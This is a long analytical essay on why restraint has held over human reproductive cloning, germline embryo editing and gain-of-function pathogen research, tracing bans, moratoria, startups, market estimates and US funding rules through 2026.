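Biologists had learned to clone much more difficult species, but after more than twenty years they still needed ten or more surrogates for each birth. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, a paper on monkey cloning, puts the live birth rate at 5–20% for cattle and 1–3% for most other mammals.

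### Bans and the dispute over research

Some governments banned human reproductive cloning long before it was possible. By the early 2000s, 24 countries had done so, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, South Africa and Brazil, according to an MIT Technology Review essay from that period. Many other countries never passed a ban.

The United States came close to banning all human cloning, including for research. President George W. Bush and the House of Representatives wanted the ban, but according to the essay, the mere prospect of medical benefits from research cloning blocked it in the Senate.

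The same dispute divided the United Nations. Its members began negotiating a treaty against cloning babies but couldn't agree whether to forbid research cloning too. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration that calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, and several governments voted against it to protect research.

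This dispute is evidence that an expected payoff can weaken restraint, but not that timing is what matters. Nobody was close to selling a treatment made from cloned embryos. The payoff was also diffuse, since most of it would have gone to future patients.

### Why the forecasts failed

The same essay predicted that human cloning would "almost surely happen" and that, once it was safe for mother and child, market demand would probably overcome the remaining moral objections. It argued from precedent. Many people had once regarded artificial insemination as a form of adultery, the American Medical Association had wanted to prohibit in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and critics had condemned surrogacy as exploitation, but all three became common once they helped people to have children. Polls suggested that 6–7% of American adults already favoured human cloning, and infertile couples, gay couples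 and bereaved parents were asking for it.

Other writers expected human cloning sooner. Karpf read the back issues of *Wired* and found that its writers argued between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was inevitable. A February 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months, and described an infrastructure emerging "to satisfy a market that doesn't quite exist yet".

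In hindsight, nobody was about to make money from human cloning, but in 2001 some well-informed people expected customers soon, and governments banned it anyway. Their forecasts complicate the usual view that the technology was easy to give up because it was not close to earning revenue. However, few investors seem to have shared their confidence, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that cloning babies was dangerous and likely to fail.

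The lack of cloned children doesn't refute the essay's main prediction, which depended on cloning being safe. But the essay was wrong about how cloning would become safe. It predicted that research cloning would improve the technique until a doctor could use it to start a pregnancy. In 2006 and 2007, scientists found a way to turn adult cells directly into induced pluripotent stem cells, which are very like embryonic stem cells but can be made without eggs or embryos. This removed most of the medical reason for cloning human embryos, and much of the work that might have made reproductive cloning safer disappeared as well.

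Karpf blames the forecasts on a false picture of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules and society has to adapt. Secretly cloning a person at a university would have taken a team willing to lie to its ethics board and risk their careers. It would also have been expensive. President Clinton had cut off federal funding for human cloning, and Karpf argues that private investors rarely pay for basic research until the scientific uncertainty has become an ordinary financial risk. On this account, restraint was part of the reason there was no market. Karpf thinks the leaders of AI companies use the same rhetoric as the cloners when they call artificial general intelligence inevitable, because it changes the question from whether to build something to when.

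This explains why no maverick solved the problem in 2001. It is less convincing after 2013, when Mitalipov's team published a method that other laboratories could follow. A private fertility clinic already has access to eggs, embryologists and surrogates, and doesn't need a federal grant.

### Greely's puzzle

Greely, a law professor at Stanford, was more surprised by the silence after 2013 than by the lack of a cloned baby. People had kept announcing that they were about to clone a human while it was impossible, and stopped once it looked possible. Most of the obvious explanations account only for the absence of clones, but a good one must also account for why the announcements stopped.

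Demand for human cloning was probably too small to support an industry, because few people would want a clone of themselves or a relative, and most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs or sperm. But a first attempt needs only one customer, and Greely points out that there are still grieving parents, and more egocentric billionaires than before, some of whom are openly pursuing immortality. There is also no sign that demand fell after 2002.

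Low success rates can't explain why people stopped making announcements about human cloning, because the odds were better in 2018 than in 1998. They would still be an obstacle. If people were as hard to clone as macaques, one birth would require at least ten surrogates, and most of the pregnancies would end in loss. At an assumed $100,000 per surrogate, it would cost at least $1 million, which a billionaire could afford but most couples could not. Finding doctors and surrogates willing to accept those odds, and the risk of a badly ill child, would be harder than finding the money.

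Greely notes that cloning laws had not changed much in two decades. Pet owners get around restrictions by having their animals cloned abroad, and someone who wanted to clone a person could have tried the same in a country without a ban. The prison sentence of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited embryos, may have frightened others, but it came at the end of 2019, after most of the silence about human cloning.

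Polls support the stigma explanation independently of any ban. Only 6–7% of Americans favoured human cloning, but a majority supported cloning embryos for research, so most people objected to the purpose and not the technique. Attitudes to cloning pets are more relaxed. Lori Kogan, who studies relationships between people and animals at Colorado State University, asks "who are we to judge?" if a cloned pet brings its owner peace. But the stigma was at least as strong when Seed and Clonaid sought publicity, and they seemed to enjoy the outrage.

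The **loss of the medical rationale** did come at about the right time. Induced pluripotent stem cells gave ambitious biologists an easier and less controversial way to pursue the same treatments, though some research cloning continued, as in *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Stem cells also attract wealthy people who hope to live longer. When the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (Landymore, 2026) explained that he had only had some of his cells turned into stem cells. But stem cells don't replace cloning for someone who wants a child.

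Fear of ridicule may also explain the lack of announcements. After Clonaid's unverified claims of cloned babies and Hwang's fraud, an announcement without proof was likely to be mocked, and Greely recalls that people stopped listening to Zavos. Anyone making a serious attempt would also have good reason to keep quiet, so the silence is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

A recent case suggests that some interest remains. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, the founder of the Californian startup R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as spare bodies for people who need organs, according to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society. The company says it is developing animal "organ sacks" to replace animal testing. It called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals. The denial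 contrasts sharply with the publicity that Clonaid sought, and suggests that a company with investors has more to lose from the stigma than a religious group does.

### How much the comparison can prove

Cloning is strong evidence against technological inevitability. People have cloned animals for three decades, but there is no confirmed case of anyone using the same technique to make a child, even though many countries had no ban to enforce. This restraint held even as companies sold cloned animals and claimed that their methods were getting safer.

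The contrast between animal and human cloning is much weaker evidence about revenue, because moral status differs along with revenue. The pattern does fit the weak form of the claim, with sales where restraint is loose and none where it is firm. But if a cloned puppy dies, its owner can try again and most people will think no great wrong has occurred, whereas if a cloned baby dies or suffers, a person has been harmed for the sake of an experiment. That difference would deter customers, doctors and legislators even if a clinic could open tomorrow.

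A few dozen British pet owners were enough to support an arrangement with American cloners. Nobody is known to have set up a similar service for would-be parents in a country without a ban, which suggests that something other than law was stopping sellers. A lack of profit could explain this, but so could a lack of doctors willing to do the work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a case in which two uses of the same technique both involved human children, and clinics already had customers who might want either.

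## Human embryos: screening is sold, editing is withheld

Fertility treatment comes close to such a case. American companies sell would-be parents genetic tests that help them choose among their embryos, but nobody can lawfully offer them an embryo with edited genes. The same clinics could provide both services to the same customers, and both would lead to the birth of a child. Editing is much riskier, however, because it changes an embryo's DNA, while screening only reads it.

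### Screening, treatment and editing

Screening and embryo editing both start with IVF. IVF led to about 96,000 American births in 2023, or 2.6% of the total, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. A doctor typically collects 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones. After five or six days, a few have usually grown into embryos that the clinic can transfer or freeze.

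To screen these embryos, an embryologist removes a few cells from each and a laboratory reads their DNA. If the parents are worried about a single-gene disease, such as cystic fibrosis, the laboratory looks for the faulty version of the gene. Traits such as height and intelligence depend on many genes, each with a tiny effect, so the laboratory calculates a polygenic score by multiplying the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect and adding up the results. The parents can only choose from the few embryos they have, so even an accurate score can't give them a child very different from the ones they might have had anyway.

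Genomic Prediction was the first company to offer polygenic screening of embryos, according to *Chase Denecke*, the Foresight Institute's profile of a former employee. In June 2025 a competitor, Nucleus Genomics, announced a $5,999 service. The traits it listed included heart disease and cancer, but also intelligence, baldness, eye colour and left-handedness, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. The rules are stricter in parts of Europe. *Innovation and Interdependence* (O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, 2024) notes that the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, prohibits genetic screening for purposes unrelated to health. The United States isn't a party to the treaty.

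Doctors can also edit the genes of a patient who has already been born. This somatic editing changes body cells that play no part in reproduction, so the patient's children don't inherit the changes. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy, a sickle cell disease treatment and the first approved product based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Doctors in Philadelphia later used a custom CRISPR therapy to correct a single letter of DNA in a baby's liver cells. Gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, and some have caused fatal immune reactions.

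Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm. If it works, the change reaches every cell of the child's body, including those that become eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

| | Embryo screening | Somatic editing | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Helps parents choose an embryo | Changes some of a patient's cells | Changes the DNA of a future child |
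| Do descendants inherit a change? | No, since nothing changes | No | Yes |
| US status in 2026 | On sale | Approved products on sale | Illegal to start a pregnancy |
| Price | $5,999 from Nucleus | Often millions of dollars | No sales |

Germline editing has no price yet, but in 2024 Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated that it could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. A laboratory would only have to treat a single cell in a dish, whereas somatic editing has to reach billions of cells inside a living person.

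### Why an edited embryo is hard to check

In the original form of CRISPR, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts both strands. Scientists can supply a piece of DNA with the correct sequence, which the cell may copy when it repairs the break.

The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place, which produces an off-target edit. In one 2020 study that Undark cites, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of off-target edits. Even when the enzyme cuts in the right place, the cell may repair the break badly, ignore the template, or lose an entire chromosome.

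Another problem is mosaicism, in which the editing works in some of an embryo's cells but not in others, or changes them in different ways. An embryologist can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may not be typical of the rest. If 10% of an embryo's cells carry a harmful edit and the embryologist tests five at random, the chance that all five look healthy is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. In a 2020 report, the US science and medicine academies and Britain's Royal Society wrote that it was "difficult to envision" a method that could confirm, before a pregnancy, that every cell was correctly edited.

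Newer tools reduce some of these risks. Base editing swaps one letter of DNA for another without cutting both strands. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using it on two genes in human embryos, without the widespread chromosome damage that the older method had caused. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* points out that the embryos still had off-target edits and mosaicism, and that the team discovered new ways editing can harm an embryo's development. The Center campaigns against heritable editing, but Egli's team also judged that clinical use "remains premature", according to an extract on the Center's website.

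Screening and editing differ greatly in safety. An inaccurate polygenic score may waste the parents' money or lead them to choose one healthy embryo over another, whereas a bad edit could give a child a disease that nobody in the family had before.

### What holds editing back

In the United States, the main legal barrier is a rider that Congress has attached to federal spending bills every year for about a decade. It bars the FDA from considering any proposal for a clinical study with gene-edited embryos, which in practice makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. The rider does not cover laboratory research. A separate provision denies federal money to research on human embryos, but there is no outright ban on editing them in a privately funded laboratory, according to *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025).

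The rider lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, so companies that wanted to edit embryos would only have to persuade Congress to leave one paragraph out of a budget, not to pass a new law. Its survival for ten years is therefore notable, although there was hardly an industry to lobby against it until 2025.

Canada, Brazil, Australia and much of western Europe ban germline editing by law, while some countries rely on guidelines and others have few rules. Private patent holders can also restrict it. The Broad Institute, where scientists developed base editing, forbids human germline modification in its written CRISPR licences. This makes it harder for companies to use the best tools, but non-profit institutions and government agencies don't need a written licence for their own research.

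These restraints have had one known breach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child came from the same experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China and South Korea tightened their rules. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* still counted only these three known gene-edited children in April 2026, so restraint has held by the standard used for the other cases.

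He Jiankui's breach is poor evidence that time to revenue predicts restraint. He was running an experiment rather than a commercial clinic, and ambition was probably enough to motivate him. Parents who want to protect a child from HIV also have easier ways to do it.

In May 2025 three professional bodies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. They represent much of the somatic gene and cell therapy field, including the companies that sell its products. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) gives their reasons: editing embryos isn't safe, countries haven't agreed on the ethics or built the institutions to regulate it, and other treatments leave no compelling medical need for it. The three bodies want stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for scientists who edit embryos without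 permission, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials.

Two of the signatories' leaders may well believe all of this and still have a commercial interest in it. The Alliance alone has more than 400 members in 25 countries. If a gene-edited baby were born with a serious illness, the public might turn against all gene editing, and the declaration warns that moving too soon could damage the whole field's credibility. In Wilson's terms, this is close to interest-group politics, in which an established industry supports restraining a newcomer that could hurt its business.

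### How much money is at stake

Few couples need editing to avoid passing on a disease. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to become ill, on average three in four of their embryos will be free of the disease, and screening can find them. KQED describes carrier testing and IVF embryo selection as two extremely effective approaches that already exist. Screening fails only when every embryo would be affected, which happens if both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene, or if one faulty copy is enough to cause the disease and one parent has two.

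A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit this description, and called even that a likely overestimate. If every family paid $1 million, annual sales would be under $12 million. That price is plausible for a gene therapy, but it is hundreds of times Harrington's estimate of the cost.

Discounted at 15% a year, a permanent income of $12 million a year from this market is worth $80 million to an investor if it starts at once, $38 million if it starts in five years, and $18 million if it starts in ten. These are upper limits, since they leave out all costs and assume that the technique will work. Preventive has raised $30 million. Given the cost of research and the chance of failure, that sum would be hard to justify with the American medical market alone, even if the company could open a clinic in five years.

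There are more potential patients abroad, but treating them is unlikely to earn a company much. The 2020 academies' report estimated that India might have up to 200 couples who would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder. At $10,000 per couple, treating them all would bring in a one-time total of at most $2 million. Thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa may be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. They would benefit greatly from a cheap and safe procedure, but a company could earn little by providing it.

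The medical market would be larger if doctors also edited embryos for couples who could use screening instead. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, suggests helping older women who produce only one or two embryos in each round of IVF. But the leading methods inject CRISPR before an embryo is old enough to test, so a clinic would have to edit all of a couple's embryos, including the healthy ones.

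Enhancement could attract far more customers. Max Berry, who co-founded a company called Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that germline editing had no real benefit against disease because screening already served that purpose, and his slide read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". If the parents of one in ten children born through IVF in the United States paid $50,000 per child for editing, sales would be $480 million a year, 40 times the upper limit for disease. Both the price and the share are guesses, but even much lower sales would exceed the medical market.

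This larger market is also much further away. Traits such as intelligence depend on many genes and on a child's surroundings, so changing a few genes would do little, and changing hundreds would create many more chances for error. A few people might pay anyway. Two would-be makers of enhanced babies told MIT Technology Review (2019) that they had a potential customer, though they had done only preliminary work on animals. One of them, Bryan Bishop, thought that making such a baby could take a few years, but seven years later there is no sign of one.

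### The startups of 2025 and 2026

Commercial interest in editing embryos grew suddenly. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who had worked on the problem for six years, told Undark that he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take it to the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025. Their records so far are mixed:

- **Bootstrap Bio**, a Californian company, made intelligence part of its pitch and was seeking money from investors in mid-2025. It stopped work later that year. Its co-founder Chase Denecke told WIRED that it had promising laboratory results but ran out of money because too few investors were interested.
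- **Manhattan Genomics** launched in New York in August 2025, with the aim of preventing disease, and worked for about four months. Its founders, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli, fell out over a separate company with the same name in the Cayman Islands. Tie said that she had returned the investors' money.
- **Preventive** announced its $30 million in October 2025. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. It did not reply when WIRED asked about its status in 2026.
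- **Origin Genomics** is Tie's next company, launched in March 2026. In its launch statement, Origin Genomics promised to work only in the United States and to follow federal rules, and described itself as solely focused on research.

Only Bootstrap's closure provides much evidence about revenue. Investors may have doubted that there would be customers, that the science would work, or that governments would ever allow it, and we can't tell which from Denecke's explanation. Manhattan closed because of a quarrel, before it had produced much that anyone could have valued. Preventive raised its money under the same legal restrictions as the other two, so those restrictions don't deter every investor. But it is a public benefit corporation, which pursues a social purpose as well as profit, and billionaires can afford to back a project they don't expect to be profitable.

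Origin may be able to earn income sooner from mitochondrial replacement, a form of IVF that uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on faulty mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Britain and Australia permit the procedure, and Origin hopes to offer it if new American laws allow. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, as a way around the federal limits on both mitochondrial replacement and editing. Offering mitochondrial replacement first would test whether a company can use a less controversial procedure to win acceptance for editing. Origin's ethics statement limits its work to disease. Asked about enhancement in an article reposted as Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, Tie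 said that the technology wasn't ready but did not rule enhancement out.

Bootstrap considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, and Preventive considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Berry told the Berkeley conference that, with enough money, someone could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. No company has announced doing so.

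The forecasts behind these plans differ widely. In June 2025, Amato thought editing was three to five years from being ready for patients, while the three professional bodies estimated that it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. Berry, who gave the shortest estimate, wanted people to fund the work, and the longest came from organisations whose members sell competing treatments. Anyone measuring expected time to revenue has to choose between forecasters who had reasons to give short or long estimates.

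### Do scientists and scandals cross borders?

Going abroad has worked for other procedures. According to O'Brien-Udry and Pratt, some American scientists moved genetic work on embryos to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to avoid breaking federal law. The pair also tested whether gene-editing researchers in general moved to countries with looser rules after scientists introduced CRISPR in 2012.

They used about 120,000 papers on genetic engineering from 2002 to 2021 to track where more than 100,000 researchers worked. They then gave 39 countries a score for the strictness of their gene-editing rules, from −2.1 to 3.3. In simplified form, their model is

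$$M_{ijt} = \beta_1 D_{ij} + \beta_2 C_t + \beta_3 (D_{ij} \times C_t) + \text{controls}$$

*M* is the number of researchers who moved from country *i* to country *j* in year *t*. *D* is the strictness of country *j*'s rules minus the strictness of country *i*'s, and *C* is 1 from 2012 on and 0 before. If CRISPR made researchers keener to escape strict rules, *β*<sub>3</sub> should be negative.

For each extra point of strictness, a destination attracted about 0.034 fewer researchers a year from each other country, a result that is only just statistically significant (standard error 0.017). By this estimate, a strict country such as Germany lost about 31 researchers between 2012 and 2019, or about four a year. Patent applications from stricter countries also fell relative to those of less strict countries after 2012. The result for clinical trials of gene therapy was weaker, and there was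 no clear change in how often researchers wrote papers with foreign colleagues.

Rules therefore seem to have a small influence on where scientists work, though even this effect may have another cause. The permissive countries include China and the United States, which might have attracted gene-editing researchers because they were spending heavily on the subject. The model controls for total research spending, and O'Brien-Udry and Pratt found no similar movement in an unrelated field, but neither check rules out a boom in gene editing specifically. Most of these researchers also did work unrelated to human reproduction. A scientist who moves from Germany to the United States still can't lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so the movement of researchers isn't evidence that scientists are getting around this particular restraint.

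The second test was a survey experiment on 1,075 Americans in July 2020. Everyone read a short description of gene editing. Some then read an invented news story about scientists who had deleted genes linked to cancer from a group of babies. The story was set in the United States, Britain or China, depending on the version. All participants rated their agreement with four statements from 0 to 10.

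An American scandal lowered support for patients' access to gene-editing treatments, support for public funding of research, and trust in American scientists by about half a point each. A Chinese scandal also lowered all three. A British one clearly lowered support for funding, but its effect on support for access to treatment was less certain, and it had no clear effect on trust. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt couldn't distinguish the effects of foreign scandals from those of domestic ones. None of the stories increased demand for stricter regulation, perhaps because most people already wanted it.

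A rating that someone gives minutes after reading an invented story can't show how long a backlash would last or whether patients would refuse treatment. But according to the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, gene therapy lost public support and investors for about a decade after 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in 1999. Companies that sell somatic therapies therefore have good reason to worry about an edited baby born in Honduras, even if they never do business there.

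Revenue from one use of a technique can also strengthen restraint on another, if a scandal would hurt both. This helps explain why the gene therapy industry asked for a moratorium that its own companies would have to obey. They were giving up a market worth perhaps $12 million a year to protect a much larger one. In a forecast cited by O’Brien-Udry and Pratt, the market for all gene editing was worth about $3.8 billion in 2019 and would pass $10 billion within five years.

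### Does the restraint prevent the revenue?

Time to revenue may explain why governments tolerate embryo screening, which companies were already selling, but restrict embryo editing, which nobody was selling. The order of events is consistent with this, since clinics were testing embryos for disease before companies added scores for intelligence, and the newer service therefore entered a business that already had customers and staff. People object to both screening and editing on some of the same grounds, including eugenics and unequal access, but those objections have not been enough to stop Nucleus from advertising screening.

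But the causation also runs partly the other way, because government restrictions help keep editing from earning revenue. No company can run an American trial while the rider lasts, so none can show that its product is safe or ask permission to sell it. The licences and the threat of prison may also put off investors and scientists. Still, lifting the restrictions would not immediately create a large market. There would be fewer than a dozen obvious medical customers a year in the United States, and no reliable way to confirm that their embryos were safe. No commercial service has opened in countries with few rules either.

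Embryo editing seems to carry less stigma than human cloning did. A 2020 Pew Research Center survey found majorities in all 20 countries in favour of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But in 16 of those countries, most people also considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so their views may depend heavily on the question. A 2026 poll in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy found more support than opposition even for editing embryos to prevent asthma. The Center for Genetics and Society objects that the pollsters told people almost nothing about how editing works or what could go wrong. Still, only a small minority of Americans favoured human cloning, so editing starts with much more public support.

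Professional opinion seems to be softening too. A 2026 column excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists who privately think it is time to be less cautious, and an investor who wants "a more liberal approach". After the Columbia results, Alexis Komor, who studies gene editing at the University of California, San Diego, said "the cat's out of the bag", according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

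Others responded by asking for more restraint. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, by the stem cell biologist Knoepfler (2026), called for a temporary moratorium. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case for waiting at least ten years. An opinion piece by Tie in *Trends in Genetics* revived the argument at the end of September. People are debating the restraint more openly than they did before 2025, but nobody has yet broken it again.

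Better editing tools bring a product closer to sale and also weaken the main argument against it, so the new companies are not proof that approaching revenue weakens restraint. If scientists solved mosaicism and Congress then dropped the rider, companies would start earning money at about the time restraint ended, but a moratorium meant to last until the procedure was safe would have worked as intended.

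Nucleus's involvement is a better sign of commercial pressure. The company's chief clinical officer is a co-author of the Columbia paper, and Nucleus plans to pay for the next phase of the research. Its spokesperson described the company as a natural route for bringing such technologies into clinical care, as part of a "full 'Genetic Optimization' stack". Until now, screening has mostly been a substitute for editing. A screening company that sees editing as its next product already has income, customers and links to fertility clinics, none of which Bootstrap had when it ran out of money. If lobbying by such companies ended the rider while embryologists still couldn't tell whether an embryo's untested cells were healthy, that would be much stronger evidence that revenue had ended the restraint.

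## Gain-of-function research: restraint without sales to lose

Since 2012, scientists and the US government have halted gain-of-function research, resumed it and rewritten its rules several times, and the debate continues. If money is what makes restraint fail, this work should have been easy to restrain, because gain-of-function researchers, unlike companies that want to edit embryos, don't hope to have customers one day.

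### What it is and who gains

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger trait, and most are uncontroversial. The dispute is about the few that use an organism that could cause a pandemic and might make it deadlier or better at spreading. Scientists who run these experiments hope to learn which changes to watch for in nature.

If that knowledge helped to prevent a pandemic, nearly everyone would benefit, but nobody could charge for it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) draws on interviews with eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

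The scientists gain papers, promotions and grants. Their funders, chiefly the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gain a way to meet their duty to prepare for outbreaks and biological attacks. These rewards are small compared with an industry's revenue, but they go to identifiable people who will notice if they lose them.

Vaccine development is the closest thing to a commercial use, and American officials have mostly not restricted it. They exempted vaccine development and production from their 2017 review system, and their 2026 ban does not cover essential medical products. This fits the weak form of the claim, since the work nearest to sales got the lightest restraint. But a health department would want to protect vaccines even if they earned nothing.

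### The voluntary halt of 2012

In late 2011, news emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch respiratory diseases much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers published a letter promising to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year to give governments time to debate the risks. When they ended it in January 2013, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules to keep waiting. One of those countries was the United States, which issued new funding requirements in February (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013, *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*).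 Fouchier also had European funding, so he didn't need to wait for the US rules.

Nobody is known to have broken the halt. Those who joined also gave up little. The leading laboratories all stopped together, so none fell behind a rival. The two teams at the centre of the dispute had to delay new discoveries, but they still got credit for their earlier work because they published their ferret papers in 2012, while the halt was in force.

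### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next halt followed a series of accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes two of them. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and in July, government researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room.

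That October the U.S. government stopped releasing new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. SARS and MERS are lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause was to last until officials adopted a new policy. Among projects already under way, the government stopped those done under contract but only asked scientists with grants to pause.

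NIH identified 21 projects that included experiments of this kind. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that 10 of them had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. That left 11 projects nationwide without an exception.

Days after the announcement, several researchers told a federal advisory board that the pause would do harm, as KCUR (2014) reported. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS, called it potentially the worst possible time to stop, because people were still catching the disease. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said that NIH had told her to stop projects that included tracking the flu viruses already in circulation. None of these scientists stood to lose a sale. They did have laboratories to run, but it would be unfair to attribute all of their resistance to self-interest, because their public health argument had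 merit and officials accepted part of it when they granted the exceptions.

Some laboratories didn't even lose their funding. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page of the federal health department's preparedness office, describes two flu projects that NIH had agreed to fund in 2013. When the pause began, the researchers gave up certain experiments, but NIH let them spend the money on other work under the same awards.

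The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its new review system was ready. Since the pause ended as planned, this moratorium counts as having held.

### Four reviews in seven years

Under the new system, an agency that wanted to fund a risky project had to refer it to a review group in the Department of Health and Human Services. The group weighed the dangers against the benefits and made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

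The group reviewed four projects in all. In 2018 it approved the two flu projects from 2013, with changes. The other two came in 2019 and 2024, and ASPR reports that the group found their riskiest parts unacceptable as proposed. GAO reports instead that the group would have allowed the 2019 work with extra safeguards, and that NIH then had the researchers choose another method. In both accounts, NIH never funded the riskiest part.

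The group was therefore strict, but it reviewed hardly any projects. Perhaps very few scientists wanted to do such dangerous work. GAO suspected that agencies were failing to refer projects because the criteria were unclear. Agencies had to refer only work "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and nobody had defined that phrase. One expert told the auditors that some people would take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but the NIH institute that funded most of this research had written its own guide to interpreting them.

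One grant shows how much depended on the definition. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, had NIH money to study coronaviruses in bats. NIH decided that the project didn't need a departmental review because nobody had shown that these newly found viruses could infect people. After the researchers reported making hybrid viruses, NIH added a condition that they must stop if the hybrids grew much better than expected. The decision not to require a review followed the rules as written, but those rules left out viruses because little was known about them.

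### From review to prohibition

The COVID-19 pandemic made gain-of-function research much more controversial. Some people suspect that a laboratory accident started the pandemic, while others think the virus spread from animals. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from gain-of-function research, though one of its eight experts thought it was beyond a reasonable doubt that COVID-19 had.

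In May 2024 the White House announced a broader review policy, though it was narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists a year earlier. People on both sides welcomed it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Universities prepared to apply it from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

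NIH began suspending projects that summer. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a measure meant to prevent pandemics. The new rules were due by early September 2025, but later that month Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed and NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology.

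The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the research into two classes. It forbids federal funding for work that is meant to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. Work that only might have such a result can go ahead if an independent review body recommends it. The ban applies to every kind of pathogen, not just those on a list of the most dangerous. It also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

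NIH's director called the new U.S. rules the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) replied that they would weaken the country's defences against disease. Even Lipsitch was unhappy with the rules, saying that officials could apply them in ways "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

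The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. ASPR has a page for the body's decisions but has not listed any. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and reviewers are in place. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) noted that in October NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Enforcement has so far meant stopping grants, with few public rulings on individual experiments.

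| Measure | What it restrained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt, 2012 | Experiments on the spread of H5N1 | Signatories ended it after a year |
| Funding pause, 2014–2017 | New federal money for some flu, SARS and MERS work | 21 projects affected, 10 later exempted |
| Review system, 2017 | Projects funded by the health department | Four projects reviewed |
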